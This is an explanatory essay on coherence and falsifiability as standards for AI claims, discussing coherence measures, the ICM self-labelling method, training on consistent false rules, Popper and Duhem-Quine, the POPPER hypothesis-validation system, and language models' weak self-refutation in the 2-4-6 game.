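Mutual support requires more than consistency. In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis called a set of statements congruent if each becomes more probable given the rest. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates this with a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. None of these statements follows logically from the other two, but each is more likely given the others. By contrast, the beliefs that copper conducts electricity and that Lima is in Peru are consistent,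 and a person's credences in them can obey every rule of probability, but neither belief supports the other.

Philosophers have proposed many measures of mutual support and have not agreed on one. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, compares two simple candidates, which for a pair of claims A and B are

$$C_1 = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A \vee B)} \qquad C_2 = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A) \times P(B)}$$

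where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects and two witnesses both say that Steve did it. *C*₁ is then 1 and *C*₂ is 0.1/0.01, or 10. If both witnesses say only that Steve, Martin or David did it, *C*₁ is still 1 but *C*₂ falls to about 3.3. The first measures how fully the witnesses agree, and the second how striking their agreement is.

These standards may not apply to language models at all. Hofweber and colleagues argue that an internal state is a belief only if being false makes it defective. On their view, a model straight out of pretraining has no beliefs, because its internal states function properly when they help predict text, whether or not the text is true. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can give the model states that count as beliefs, so they conclude that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others. This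 distinction matters less for testing a model, because if a model contradicts itself, at least one of its answers is wrong, whether or not it has beliefs.

### The accuracy argument

Breaking the rules of probability makes credences less accurate, and we can show this without knowing any facts about the subject. Suppose we score each credence by its squared error. A credence that it will rain tomorrow is then penalized by its squared distance from 1 if it rains and from 0 if it doesn't. Under this penalty, forecasters can expect to do best by stating the credences they really hold.

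| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Total error if A is true | Total error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |

The forecaster's credences of 0.7 and 0.5 add up to 1.2. Taking half of the excess off each gives 0.6 and 0.4, which have a smaller total squared error whether or not it rains, so she can tell that the second pair is better without knowing the weather. For any such pair whose sum differs from 1 by *e*, moving each credence by *e*/2 to bring the sum to 1 reduces the total squared error by *e*²/2 in both cases, which here is 0.02. Bruno de Finetti proved the general result for squared error. For any finite set of credences that breaks the rules of probability,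 there is another set that obeys them and is more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be. No such alternative exists for a set that already obeys the rules.

The gain is small, though, and depends on how the forecaster restores coherence. If she did it by cutting her credence in rain to 0.5, her error on a wet day would rise from 0.34 to 0.50. Among coherent pairs, only those that give rain a probability between about 0.59 and 0.61 are more accurate than her original pair whether or not it rains. An AI that only adjusts its probabilities until they are coherent could easily become less accurate.

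The bottom row of the table shows a more serious limit. Credences of 0.1 in rain and 0.9 in no rain are coherent, and no other pair is more accurate in both cases. But if it rains, their total error is 1.62, nearly five times that of the forecaster who broke the rules. The rules of probability restrict how credences relate to one another but don't determine how confident a forecaster should be that it will rain.

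### The isolation objection

In Arthur Conan Doyle's first Sherlock Holmes novel, Dr Watson has a war wound in his shoulder. In the second, the wound is in his leg. An editor could remove the contradiction by changing a few words. That would make the stories more coherent but no truer, because Dr Watson never existed.

Philosophers call this the isolation objection. If coherence is only a relation among beliefs, it is hard to see how it could show what the world outside them is like. A closely related objection is that many coherent systems contradict one another. One editor could move the wound to the shoulder throughout and another could move it to the leg, and the two versions would be equally coherent. LatGPT had the same difficulty, because in its church texts Scripture, the Pope's teaching and the everyday impression that the ground doesn't move were all consistent with one another.

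Coherence theorists usually reply by giving some beliefs a special status. Laurence BonJour gave a special role to beliefs that simply occur to a person, such as the belief, when she looks up, that there is a red book on the desk. Paul Thagard, whose theory concerns how well claims explain one another, gives reports of observations some acceptability that doesn't depend on what they cohere with. A novel has no such support, so these theories don't have to treat it as a rival to history.

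The reply works, but anyone who makes it must accept most of the objection. In the resulting position, which philosophers call weak foundationalism, coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have some credibility from another source. The value of coherence then depends on that source.

### When witnesses agree

Lewis gave an example of how much coherence can add to the evidence in good conditions. Several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Each report is weak evidence alone, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the witnesses had all invented the same story.

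Suppose ten people are equally likely to have committed a crime, and that each witness names the culprit 40% of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If one witness names John, the probability that he did it rises from 10% to 40%. A second witness who independently names him raises it to 80%, and a third to 96%.

This depends on two conditions. First, each witness must have some credibility on their own. If the witnesses pick names at random, the probability that John did it stays at 10% no matter how many name him. Second, the witnesses must be independent. If the second and third witnesses only repeat what the first told them, the probability stays at 40%.

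BonJour wrote in 1985 that enough agreement among independent witnesses would establish what they said even if none of them had any initial credibility. In 2002 Olsson proved that this is impossible on the usual definitions, under which witnesses are independent if, once we know whether their claim is true, one witness's report doesn't help us predict another's. Some philosophers reject these definitions. Michael Huemer, who published the first argument against BonJour in 1997, later decided that he had been mistaken and proposed weaker conditions under which agreement could help. But *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* points out that he showed only that agreement can raise the probability of a claim under these conditions, not that it must.

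Independence is the harder condition for a language model to meet. A thousand web pages that make the same claim may all have copied it from one press release. If a developer asks a model the same question a thousand times and takes the most common answer, all the answers still come from the same parameters, so a mistake in the training text can affect every one.

### Why no measure of coherence guarantees truth

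Even if the sources are independent, each is partly reliable, and other things are equal, the more coherent of two sets of reports is not always more likely to be true. Two results show this for any measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of the claims and doesn't treat the relevant cases as ties.

The first comes from Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In the model that Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, use, each of *n* sources reports one claim, and all of them have the same reliability *r*. A source with *r* = 1 never reports a falsehood, and a source with *r* = 0 is as likely to make its report if the claim is false as if it is true. Let *a*₀ be the probability, before any reports arrive, that none of the claims is false, *a*₁ the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. Once all of the reports are in, the probability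 that every claim is true is

$$P^* = \frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1(1-r) + a_2(1-r)^2 + \dots + a_n(1-r)^n}$$

Each false claim multiplies the weight of a possibility by 1 − *r*, because a partly reliable source would be less likely to have reported it. Bovens and Hartmann then compare two sets of three claims:

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | *P\** if *r* = 0.9 | *P\** if *r* = 0.5 |
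|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

With good sources, the main risk is that exactly one claim is false, and this is less likely in the second set. With poorer sources, two false reports become a real possibility, and the second set does worse because that possibility has a probability of 0.70 there. So the second set is more likely to be true if the sources are good, and the first if they are poor. The coherence of the claims doesn't depend on who reported them, so whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less likely to be true at some level of source reliability. Both sets start with the same 0.05 probability of being entirely true, so a difference in initial plausibility can't explain the reversal.

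Olsson points out that a measure could escape by calling the two sets equally coherent. Bovens and Hartmann would count that as a failure too, since they require equally coherent sets to be equally probable. Olsson's own result concerns a simpler case, in which two witnesses make exactly the same claim. Each witness is completely reliable with probability *q*, and is otherwise no better than a guesser who makes the claim with a probability equal to its initial probability *h*. After both reports, the probability of the claim is

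$$\frac{(h + q(1-h))^2}{h + q^2(1-h)}$$

If each witness has a 60% chance of being reliable, agreement raises the probability of a claim that starts at 10% to 97%, but a claim that starts at 30% reaches only 94%. Guessers would rarely agree on the less probable claim, so agreement on it is good evidence that the witnesses are reliable. If each witness has only a 5% chance of being reliable, the order reverses, with the first claim reaching 21% and the second 37%. The measure *C*₂ rates agreement on the less expected claim as more coherent, so it gives the wrong order with the poor witnesses, while a measure with the opposite ranking would give the wrong order with the better ones. Olsson proves that every measure that distinguishes between such cases sometimes gives the wrong order. *C*₁ avoids this problem by always giving full agreement a score of 1, but that score doesn't show which claim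 is more likely to be true.

The disputed part of both proofs is "other things being equal". Olsson holds the witnesses' chance of being reliable fixed but lets the claim's initial probability vary, because he takes it to be closely tied to coherence. A critic could say that initial probability should be held fixed too. Bovens and Hartmann do hold it fixed, but Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that their conditions are not clearly right either, and finds plausible alternatives that avoid the impossibility result. Changing what is held fixed can only go so far, because the more one holds fixed, the closer one comes to making coherence track truth by definition.

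These results concern guarantees, so coherence may still be useful as a rule of thumb. In computer simulations by the philosopher Staffan Angere, higher coherence usually went with higher probability on almost all of the established measures of coherence. Incoherence is also still a good reason to look for a mistake. But how persuasive a coherent set of reports should be depends on how reliable the sources are, which coherence does not establish.

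### Training a model on its own coherence

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025), a study led from Anthropic, tests these ideas in practice with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). The method is meant for training models on tasks that people find too hard to judge. It has a pretrained model label its own training examples, and it chooses the labels for their coherence alone.

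Each example is a question with a proposed answer, and the label says whether the answer is true or false. ICM gives a whole set of labelled examples *D* the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The term 𝒫(*D*) is mutual predictability. To calculate it, the algorithm hides each label in turn, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden labels. The term ℐ(*D*) counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets how much predictability matters relative to contradictions.

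If the sums 2 + 3 = 5, 4 + 4 = 9, 6 + 1 = 7 and 5 + 5 = 12 are labeled true, false, true and false, anyone who knows arithmetic can guess the label of a fifth sum. If the labels are true, true, false and false, the fifth is much harder to guess. A high predictability score therefore suggests that the labels follow a concept the model already has.

Labelling everything "true" would also be very predictable, so ICM counts contradictions. For mathematics and factual questions, Wen and colleagues used the rule that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. This also counts against swapping the true and false labels on every sum, since two different wrong answers would then both be labelled "true". But the rule is fairly weak. As worded, it permits labelling every answer false, and it compares only two labels at a time, so it would miss a contradiction like the one about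 the three heights.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches:

1. It labels a few examples at random. Eight usually worked well.
2. It picks another example, which may be one it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
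4. It keeps the change if the total score has gone up. If the score has gone down, it usually discards the change but sometimes keeps it, and does so less often as the search goes on.

The search uses simulated annealing, which occasionally accepts a bad change to help it leave an arrangement that no single change can improve. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used pretrained versions of Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta. When simply asked whether an answer was right, these models often did no better than guessing. After training on ICM's labels, they were about as accurate as models trained on the benchmarks' correct labels. On the task of choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses,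 training on ICM's labels worked better than training on crowdworkers' judgements. The researchers write that they were at first very sceptical of the results. They repeated the experiment with a copy of the data without the labels, and one of them replicated it on a different model with separate code.

In a harder test, the task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time and ICM about 80%, which again matched training on correct labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to help train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored the same as an assistant trained with the company's human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another model, which Anthropic had trained to judge responses, gave both scores, so they measure quality only as that model rated it.

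In the most informative experiment, which was designed to make ICM fail, the researchers made pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the word "sun", and always counted that one as better. ICM had to label the better poem in each pair without knowing this rule, and it did no better than guessing. Nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favors mentioning the sun, so a coherent set of labels was no more likely to match the researchers' preference than an incoherent one. Labels from a person who knew the rule would easily have taught it to the model.

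### Where the supervision comes from

It is puzzling that the model arrives at the correct labels if nobody supplied them. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the supervision was already in the pretrained model. Their theory covers several ways in which models improve without feedback, including debate between copies of a model.

They define the coherence of a complete set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set:

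$$\log_2 P(a_1) + \log_2 P(a_2 \mid a_1) + \log_2 P(a_3 \mid a_1, a_2) + \dots$$

Here *a*₁ is the answer to the first question, *a*₂ the answer to the second, and so on. The model scores each answer given the answers before it. ICM's score is similar, but the model predicts each label from all the others.

This is different from mutual support. Olsson rejects joint probability as a measure of coherence because it doesn't distinguish two witnesses who both name Steve from two witnesses whose lists of suspects have only Steve in common. A set of answers can score high on Qiu and colleagues' measure simply because the model assigns each answer a high probability, even if the answers are unrelated. That makes it less mysterious that the method finds correct answers, since it works partly by collecting answers to which the model already assigns a high probability.

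The main theorem concerns a learner that has a few correct labels and many unlabelled questions. Many complete sets of answers fit the labels, so the learner needs a way to choose among them. A standard approach is to maximise accuracy on the labelled questions minus a penalty for sets that are improbable under a prior, which is a set of probabilities fixed in advance. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties of this type, the prior closest to the process that generates the correct answers gives the highest guaranteed accuracy. They then argue that a pretrained language model is the closest prior available in practice, because it has learned from the largest sample of text.

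The guarantee does not fully cover ICM, which uses no correct labels, but they offer a conjecture about when the result carries over. Their experiments are preliminary, and they did not compare their penalty directly with others. But the theory explains the sun poems well, because it implies that making a model's answers agree won't produce a preference absent from its prior.

It also connects ICM with the older argument about witnesses. Lewis held that coherence can strengthen only what already has some credibility, and here the credibility comes from pretraining. The argument depends on the claim that a pretrained model comes close to the process that generates correct answers, but the model directly approximates the process that generates text. The two processes are similar for school mathematics, since most published solutions are right. They are very different for claims about the Sun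 in LatGPT's library, where ICM would have produced a consistent set of labels that marked "the Earth stands still" as true.

### Errors that follow a rule

The quality of this prior depends on how errors in the pretraining text affect the model. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. Correct and wrong solutions were equally common in both versions, so a model that only copied frequencies would not favor either.

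The usual way to test for a preference is to compare the correct solution with one wrong solution. This is misleading if errors can take many forms. Suppose that half of the solutions to a problem are correct and the rest are spread evenly over ten different errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one 5%, so the correct solution wins every comparison although the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov instead adds up all of the wrong solutions that his error generator could have produced:

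$$\text{share} = \frac{p}{p + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct solution, and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the probabilities it assigns to the wrong ones. A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50%.

| Parameters | Share against random errors (%) | Share against one false rule (%) | One false rule, solutions of equal length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
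| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model gave 59.0% of the probability to correct solutions, a modest preference for the truth. Smaller models spread some of their probability over strings that never appeared in their training text, which lowers the measured share, so their low figures don't show that they preferred errors. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, no model preferred the correct solutions. The shares were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was closer to 50%.

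A model can predict correct solutions by learning to do the calculation, but it can predict random errors only by memorising them. If the errors follow a rule, the model can learn that rule just as it learns arithmetic.

Krestnikov's first version went further, claiming that models prefer truth because it compresses better, and that the preference grows as a false system becomes more complicated. Its main evidence came from pairwise comparisons, in which models favoured the correct solution 47% of the time against one false rule but 79% of the time against two. When Krestnikov applied the new share to the same models, he got 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two. Adding a second rule had only divided the errors into smaller groups. He has withdrawn the interpretation, along with his earlier claims that consistent errors fall below chance and that the effect appears at every model size. The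 title still refers to compression as the idea behind the work, but Krestnikov says he has not measured it.

The result for consistent errors has an exception, so consistency alone does not determine whether a falsehood survives training. In another experiment, a single false rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution by a fixed amount and left the other steps correct. At 86 million parameters the correct solutions held 55.6% of the probability, and they stayed above 50% at every size. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. The model may still learn ordinary arithmetic from the unchanged steps, which would give the true rule more support in the text than the false one.

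These models are tiny by commercial standards, but Krestnikov found the same pattern when he repeated the main comparison with models of up to about 3 billion parameters, with shares of 55% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against one false rule. All of these models learned only from artificial mathematics, and he makes no claims about commercial models. He found a similar result with Wikipedia paragraphs. When he replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", models trained on an equal mixture of real and altered text did not prefer the real paragraphs.

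The results suggest that a language model may be better at ignoring scattered mistakes than at ignoring an organised body of false belief, such as a conspiracy theory whose supporters all repeat the same story. The problem can get worse when the false belief is more common. When solutions from the false rule made up 60% of the training text, models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. ICM would probably not help such a model, because the false solutions are as easy to predict from one another as the correct ones are. Krestnikov could tell the correct solutions from the false ones because he had SymPy, an algebra program that computed the answers without using the models' training text.

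## Can an AI's claims be held to falsifiability?

SymPy can solve an algebra problem, but no program can calculate whether a gene affects a disease or whether a theory of gravity holds everywhere. People usually check such claims by working out what they should observe if the claims are true, and then looking. The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on this kind of check, and on the fact that a failed prediction can be more conclusive than a successful one.

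### One black swan

For centuries Europeans assumed that all swans were white. Every white swan fit the rule, but no number of them could prove it, because the next swan might be different. In 1697 the Dutch explorer Willem de Vlamingh found black swans in what is now Western Australia, and a single one was enough to refute the rule. If the rule is true, any given swan is white. It is therefore valid to conclude that the rule is false when a swan is not white, but invalid to conclude that the rule is true when a swan is white.

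Popper called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, he proposed falsifiability as the mark of a scientific theory. Einstein's theory of gravity had impressed him because it predicted how far the Sun would bend the light of stars behind it. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, and a different result would have refuted the theory. Popper contrasted Einstein's theory with the psychology of Freud and Adler. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life to save the child. A follower of Adler could attribute both acts to feelings of inferiority, since the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour that would count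 against Adler's theory.

Popper used falsifiability to distinguish science from other kinds of thought, and he didn't hold that unfalsifiable claims are false or meaningless. Falsifiability can't define truth, because a claim can be falsifiable but false, like "All swans are white," or true but unfalsifiable, like "Somewhere there is a black swan." No observation could have refuted the second claim, since there might always have been a black swan somewhere nobody had looked. Popper relied on Tarski's account of truth, and later tried to define closeness to the truth separately.

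Requiring only that an AI's claims be falsifiable would achieve little, because false claims such as "The Moon is made of cheese" would pass. The requirement does exclude claims too vague to check, such as a forecast that a company "may face challenges", but somebody still has to check the rest.

Passing a test supports a claim more if the claim would probably have failed the test were it false. Suppose an AI gives a hypothesis a 50% chance, and the hypothesis implies a certain result. If that result had only a 10% chance of appearing were the hypothesis false, seeing it raises the probability of the hypothesis to 91%. If the result had a 90% chance of appearing anyway, the probability rises only to 53%. Popper also preferred risky predictions, but he denied that passing tests makes a theory more probable. Critics such as the philosopher Wesley Salmon asked why, in that case, an engineer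 should rely on a well-tested theory rather than an untested one. An AI that gives advice needs an answer to that question. Popper's view doesn't provide one, but the probability calculation does, because it shows that passing a test raises a theory's probability.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Refutation is less clean than the swans suggest, because a theory seldom predicts anything by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a physicist always tests a theory *H* together with other assumptions, about the instruments, the conditions and the rest of physics. If the prediction is *O*, the logic is

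$$(H \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \dots) \rightarrow O$$

When *O* fails to appear, at least one of the statements in the brackets is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all of our beliefs in 1951, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine problem. For example, when sixteenth-century astronomers could not detect the stellar shift, followers of Copernicus could still hold that the Earth moves by giving up the assumption that the stars were fairly near, which was in fact false.

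When a prediction fails, it can be hard to tell whether to give up the theory or another assumption. By the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Mercury's orbit was also turning slightly faster than the theory predicted, so in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, later called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist. Newton's theory was wrong, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion with his new theory of gravity.

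Popper knew of the problem and answered it with a rule of conduct. Scientists may add an assumption to save a theory only if it gives them more ways to refute the theory. The assumption that Neptune existed met this condition because Le Verrier predicted where observers would find the planet. The assumption that Vulcan existed met it too, and astronomers searched for Vulcan during eclipses without success. The rule would have forbidden Newtonians to then assume that Vulcan was invisible.

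Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher who worked alongside Popper in London, thought this still made scientists give up too soon. Newtonians knew about Mercury's anomalous orbit for more than fifty years before anyone had a better theory, and they were sensible to carry on. Lakatos proposed judging a whole research programme over time. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters protect, such as Newton's laws, and a belt of other assumptions that they adjust. It is progressive while the adjustments lead to new predictions that succeed, and degenerating when they only account for facts already known. This describes the two planets well, but only in hindsight. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme might recover and set no deadline for abandoning it, so Paul Feyerabend objected that the standard ruled nothing out.

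Language models make this problem more pressing because they can easily produce a plausible excuse for any failed prediction. If a model predicts that a drug will lower blood pressure and a trial finds no effect, it can generate the excuse that the dose was too low or that the patients skipped their pills. Either may be true. Popper's rule helps because it requires each excuse to come with a further testable prediction. If the patients skipped their pills, blood tests should show little of the drug. Lakatos's standard is harder to build into a system because it requires a record of which excuses led to successful new predictions.

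### Existence and chance

Popper accepted that a bare claim of existence, such as "somewhere there is a black swan", is not falsifiable. Limiting the claim to a place that can be searched, such as one lake, can make it falsifiable. But many useful claims are hard to limit in this way. One example would prove "this program has a security flaw", but no amount of testing would refute it. The denial, "this program has no security flaws", is falsifiable because one flaw would refute it, though no amount of testing would prove it. A developer who rewarded an AI only for falsifiable claims would therefore favour the assurance that the program is safe over the warning that it isn't.

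Claims about chance raise a different difficulty. "This coin lands heads half the time" doesn't rule out any series of tosses. Even a hundred heads in a row has some probability, about one in 10³⁰. Popper again turned to a rule, under which scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as if the theory ruled them out. Statisticians similarly start from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, and calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if the null hypothesis is true. They reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a limit α that they chose beforehand, often 0.05.

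This makes refutation fallible as well, because a researcher using that limit will reject a true null hypothesis one time in twenty. The risk grows with the number of tests, so someone who runs twenty independent tests where there is nothing to find has a 64% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. An AI can run twenty tests in an afternoon, while a human researcher might take months.

### POPPER

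Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe a system that tries to control this error. They call it POPPER, after the philosopher. It takes a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a protein that immune cells use to signal to one another, and works in rounds:

1. A design agent, which is a language model with special instructions, proposes a test and states the test's own null hypothesis. It sees the names and columns of the available datasets but not the data, so it can't pick a test that it already knows will succeed.
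2. A second model scores how closely the test bears on the main hypothesis, and the system discards tests with low scores.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the code for the test and returns a p-value.
4. The system turns the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds. If the product reaches 1/α, the system rejects the main null hypothesis and calls the original hypothesis validated. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a limit of three or five tests.

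An e-value is a number that is never negative and that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. POPPER calculates it as

$$e = \kappa \, p^{\,\kappa - 1}$$

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. When the null hypothesis is true, a standard p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of *e* over that range is exactly 1. It works like a bet at fair odds against the null hypothesis. Multiplying the e-values is like staking all of one's winnings on the next bet. A gambler who starts with a dollar and bets at fair odds has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten dollars, whenever she decides to stop. In the same way, a limit of 1/α keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting a true null hypothesis at α or less, even though the system decides after each round whether to continue.

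For ZAP70, the published figures fit κ = 0.5, which makes the e-value 1/(2√*p*):

| Round | What the test looked for | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact between the ZAP70 protein and proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Correlation between the activity of ZAP70 and of the pathway's genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Genetic variants that change both ZAP70's activity and the pathway's | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
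| 4 | A link between rare variants of ZAP70 and immune traits related to interleukin-2 | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 30.78 |

Huang and colleagues give neither a p-value nor a product for round 3. But 2.67 times 23.06 is about 61.6, so their final product of 30.78 implies that round 3 contributed a factor of 0.5, as a p-value of 1 would. This is cautious, because a test that fails to run then counts slightly against the hypothesis. The final product exceeds both 10, the threshold for the α of 0.1 used in their experiments, and 20, the threshold for an α of 0.05.

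The guarantee holds only if the main null hypothesis implies the null hypothesis of every test. For example, if ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2, there must be no correlation in round 2. That is doubtful, because ZAP70 and many of the pathway's genes are active in immune cells, so their activity could rise and fall together across tissues even if ZAP70 regulated nothing. Without round 2, the product would be about 5.8, and POPPER would not have validated the hypothesis. The conclusion is correct, because ZAP70 is part of the signalling that makes immune cells produce interleukin-2, but that doesn't make the test sound.

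POPPER leaves it to the second model to judge whether the implication holds. When Huang and colleagues rated 90 tests themselves, they considered 77% strongly relevant, while the model passed about 85%. The judge matters a great deal. POPPER is supposed to validate at most 10% of false hypotheses. To test this, the researchers shuffled the columns of their datasets to destroy real relationships. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet running every part of the system, POPPER wrongly validated 8% of hypotheses about interleukin-2. The rate rose to 34% without the relevance check, and to 78% with the check but a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the mathematics was the same in each case. Shuffling also destroys misleading correlations like the one in round 2, so error rates on real data may well be higher than in these experiments.

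POPPER's code can also go wrong in the way Duhem described. For the gene RAB39A, the design agent proposed testing whether nearby variants affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked at variants that affect RAB39A's own activity in one type of white blood cell. It got a very small p-value, which refuted a different null hypothesis from the one under test, and POPPER validated a false hypothesis.

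### Why POPPER's method is not Popper's

Popper would have derived a prediction from the hypothesis about ZAP70 and tried to refute that hypothesis, whereas POPPER tries to refute the claim that the hypothesis is false. To refute a hypothesis, a scientist needs a result that must appear if the hypothesis is true. POPPER's guarantee requires a result that could appear only by chance if the hypothesis were false. Such results are much harder to find, and Popper started from the premise that evidence for a general theory never meets that standard.

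In the first round, POPPER looked for contact between the proteins and found no sign of it. A follower of Popper would have asked whether the hypothesis required such contact and, if it did, would have treated the result as a serious problem. POPPER only halved the product, and two later tests more than offset the reduction. There is a case for working this way, because "This gene has some effect" is close to a claim of existence, which no single failure refutes, and rejecting "no effect" is the standard way to support it. But the method is still a search for support, even though it keeps a strict account of the evidence.

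The system also treats a lack of support as a refutation. If POPPER runs out of rounds before it reaches the limit, it instructs the model that writes the summary to label the hypothesis false, even if the model believes the hypothesis. "Not shown" would be a more accurate label. In the experiments, POPPER validated only 58% to 64% of the hypotheses that Huang and colleagues counted as true, so it would have labelled about four in ten of them false.

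Huang and colleagues point out that a 10% error rate does not mean that 90% of validated hypotheses are true. Suppose an AI generates 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. A system that validates 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones will validate 30 true hypotheses and 95 false ones, so about three quarters of its validated hypotheses will be false. Stricter limits can reduce this share, but the system will then miss more true hypotheses.

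Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who tested 18 hypotheses on the same data had error rates close to POPPER's but took almost ten times as long. The difference in speed is clear, but with so few people and tasks, the study could have missed large differences in accuracy.

### Do models try to refute themselves?

POPPER's designers told it to look for tests, but a model without that instruction may not try to prove itself wrong. Psychologists have studied whether people do this with a number game. In 1960 Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two", tried 8-10-12, heard that it fitted, and became more confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 got there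 eventually. Those six had tried 1.79 sets that broke their current guess for every set that fitted it, while the others had tried 0.24.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models play 80 versions of the game, with rules such as "all odd" or "contains a prime". In each of 45 turns, the model stated its current guess and then proposed three numbers to test. A game counted as a success if any of the guesses was right. In one example game, the starting numbers are 12, −36 and −36, and the model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tries 2-4-4 and then 4-6-6, is told that both fit, and keeps its guess. The actual rule is that all the numbers are even. Testing 2-4-6 would have helped the model find it, because those numbers fit the rule but not the guess.

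The researchers also tried two kinds of prompt that psychologists had developed for people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test numbers with the opposite feature. Dual-Goal tells it to discover two rules, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't. Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised the success rate from 42% to 56% on average. That average covers only the models that reason at length before answering. Splitting their eleven entries into two groups gives a more mixed result:

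| | No special prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six entries with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five entries without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The eleven entries cover eight models, because three appear both with and without reasoning. Turning on reasoning raised the success of all three but made them less likely to test numbers that broke their guess, one of them much less likely. Trying to refute one's own guess therefore isn't the only way to find the right rule.

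Jhaveri and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on tests that it had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt. It became better at the number game without the prompt, and at a different game about which objects switch on a machine. Given up to five more attempts after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of a set of competition mathematics problems instead of 33%. On those problems, however, the model was told when its answer was wrong, so the training helped it use a refutation, which is easier than finding one. A larger model improved by much less, and the difference could have been due to chance.

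These experiments treat a test that fits the current guess as a sign of bias. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed in 1987 that this can be a mistake, because a fitting test can also refute a guess. It depends on how the guess relates to the rule:

| The guess | The rule | A set that refutes the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers going up by two | Increasing numbers | 1-2-3 breaks the guess but gets a "yes" |
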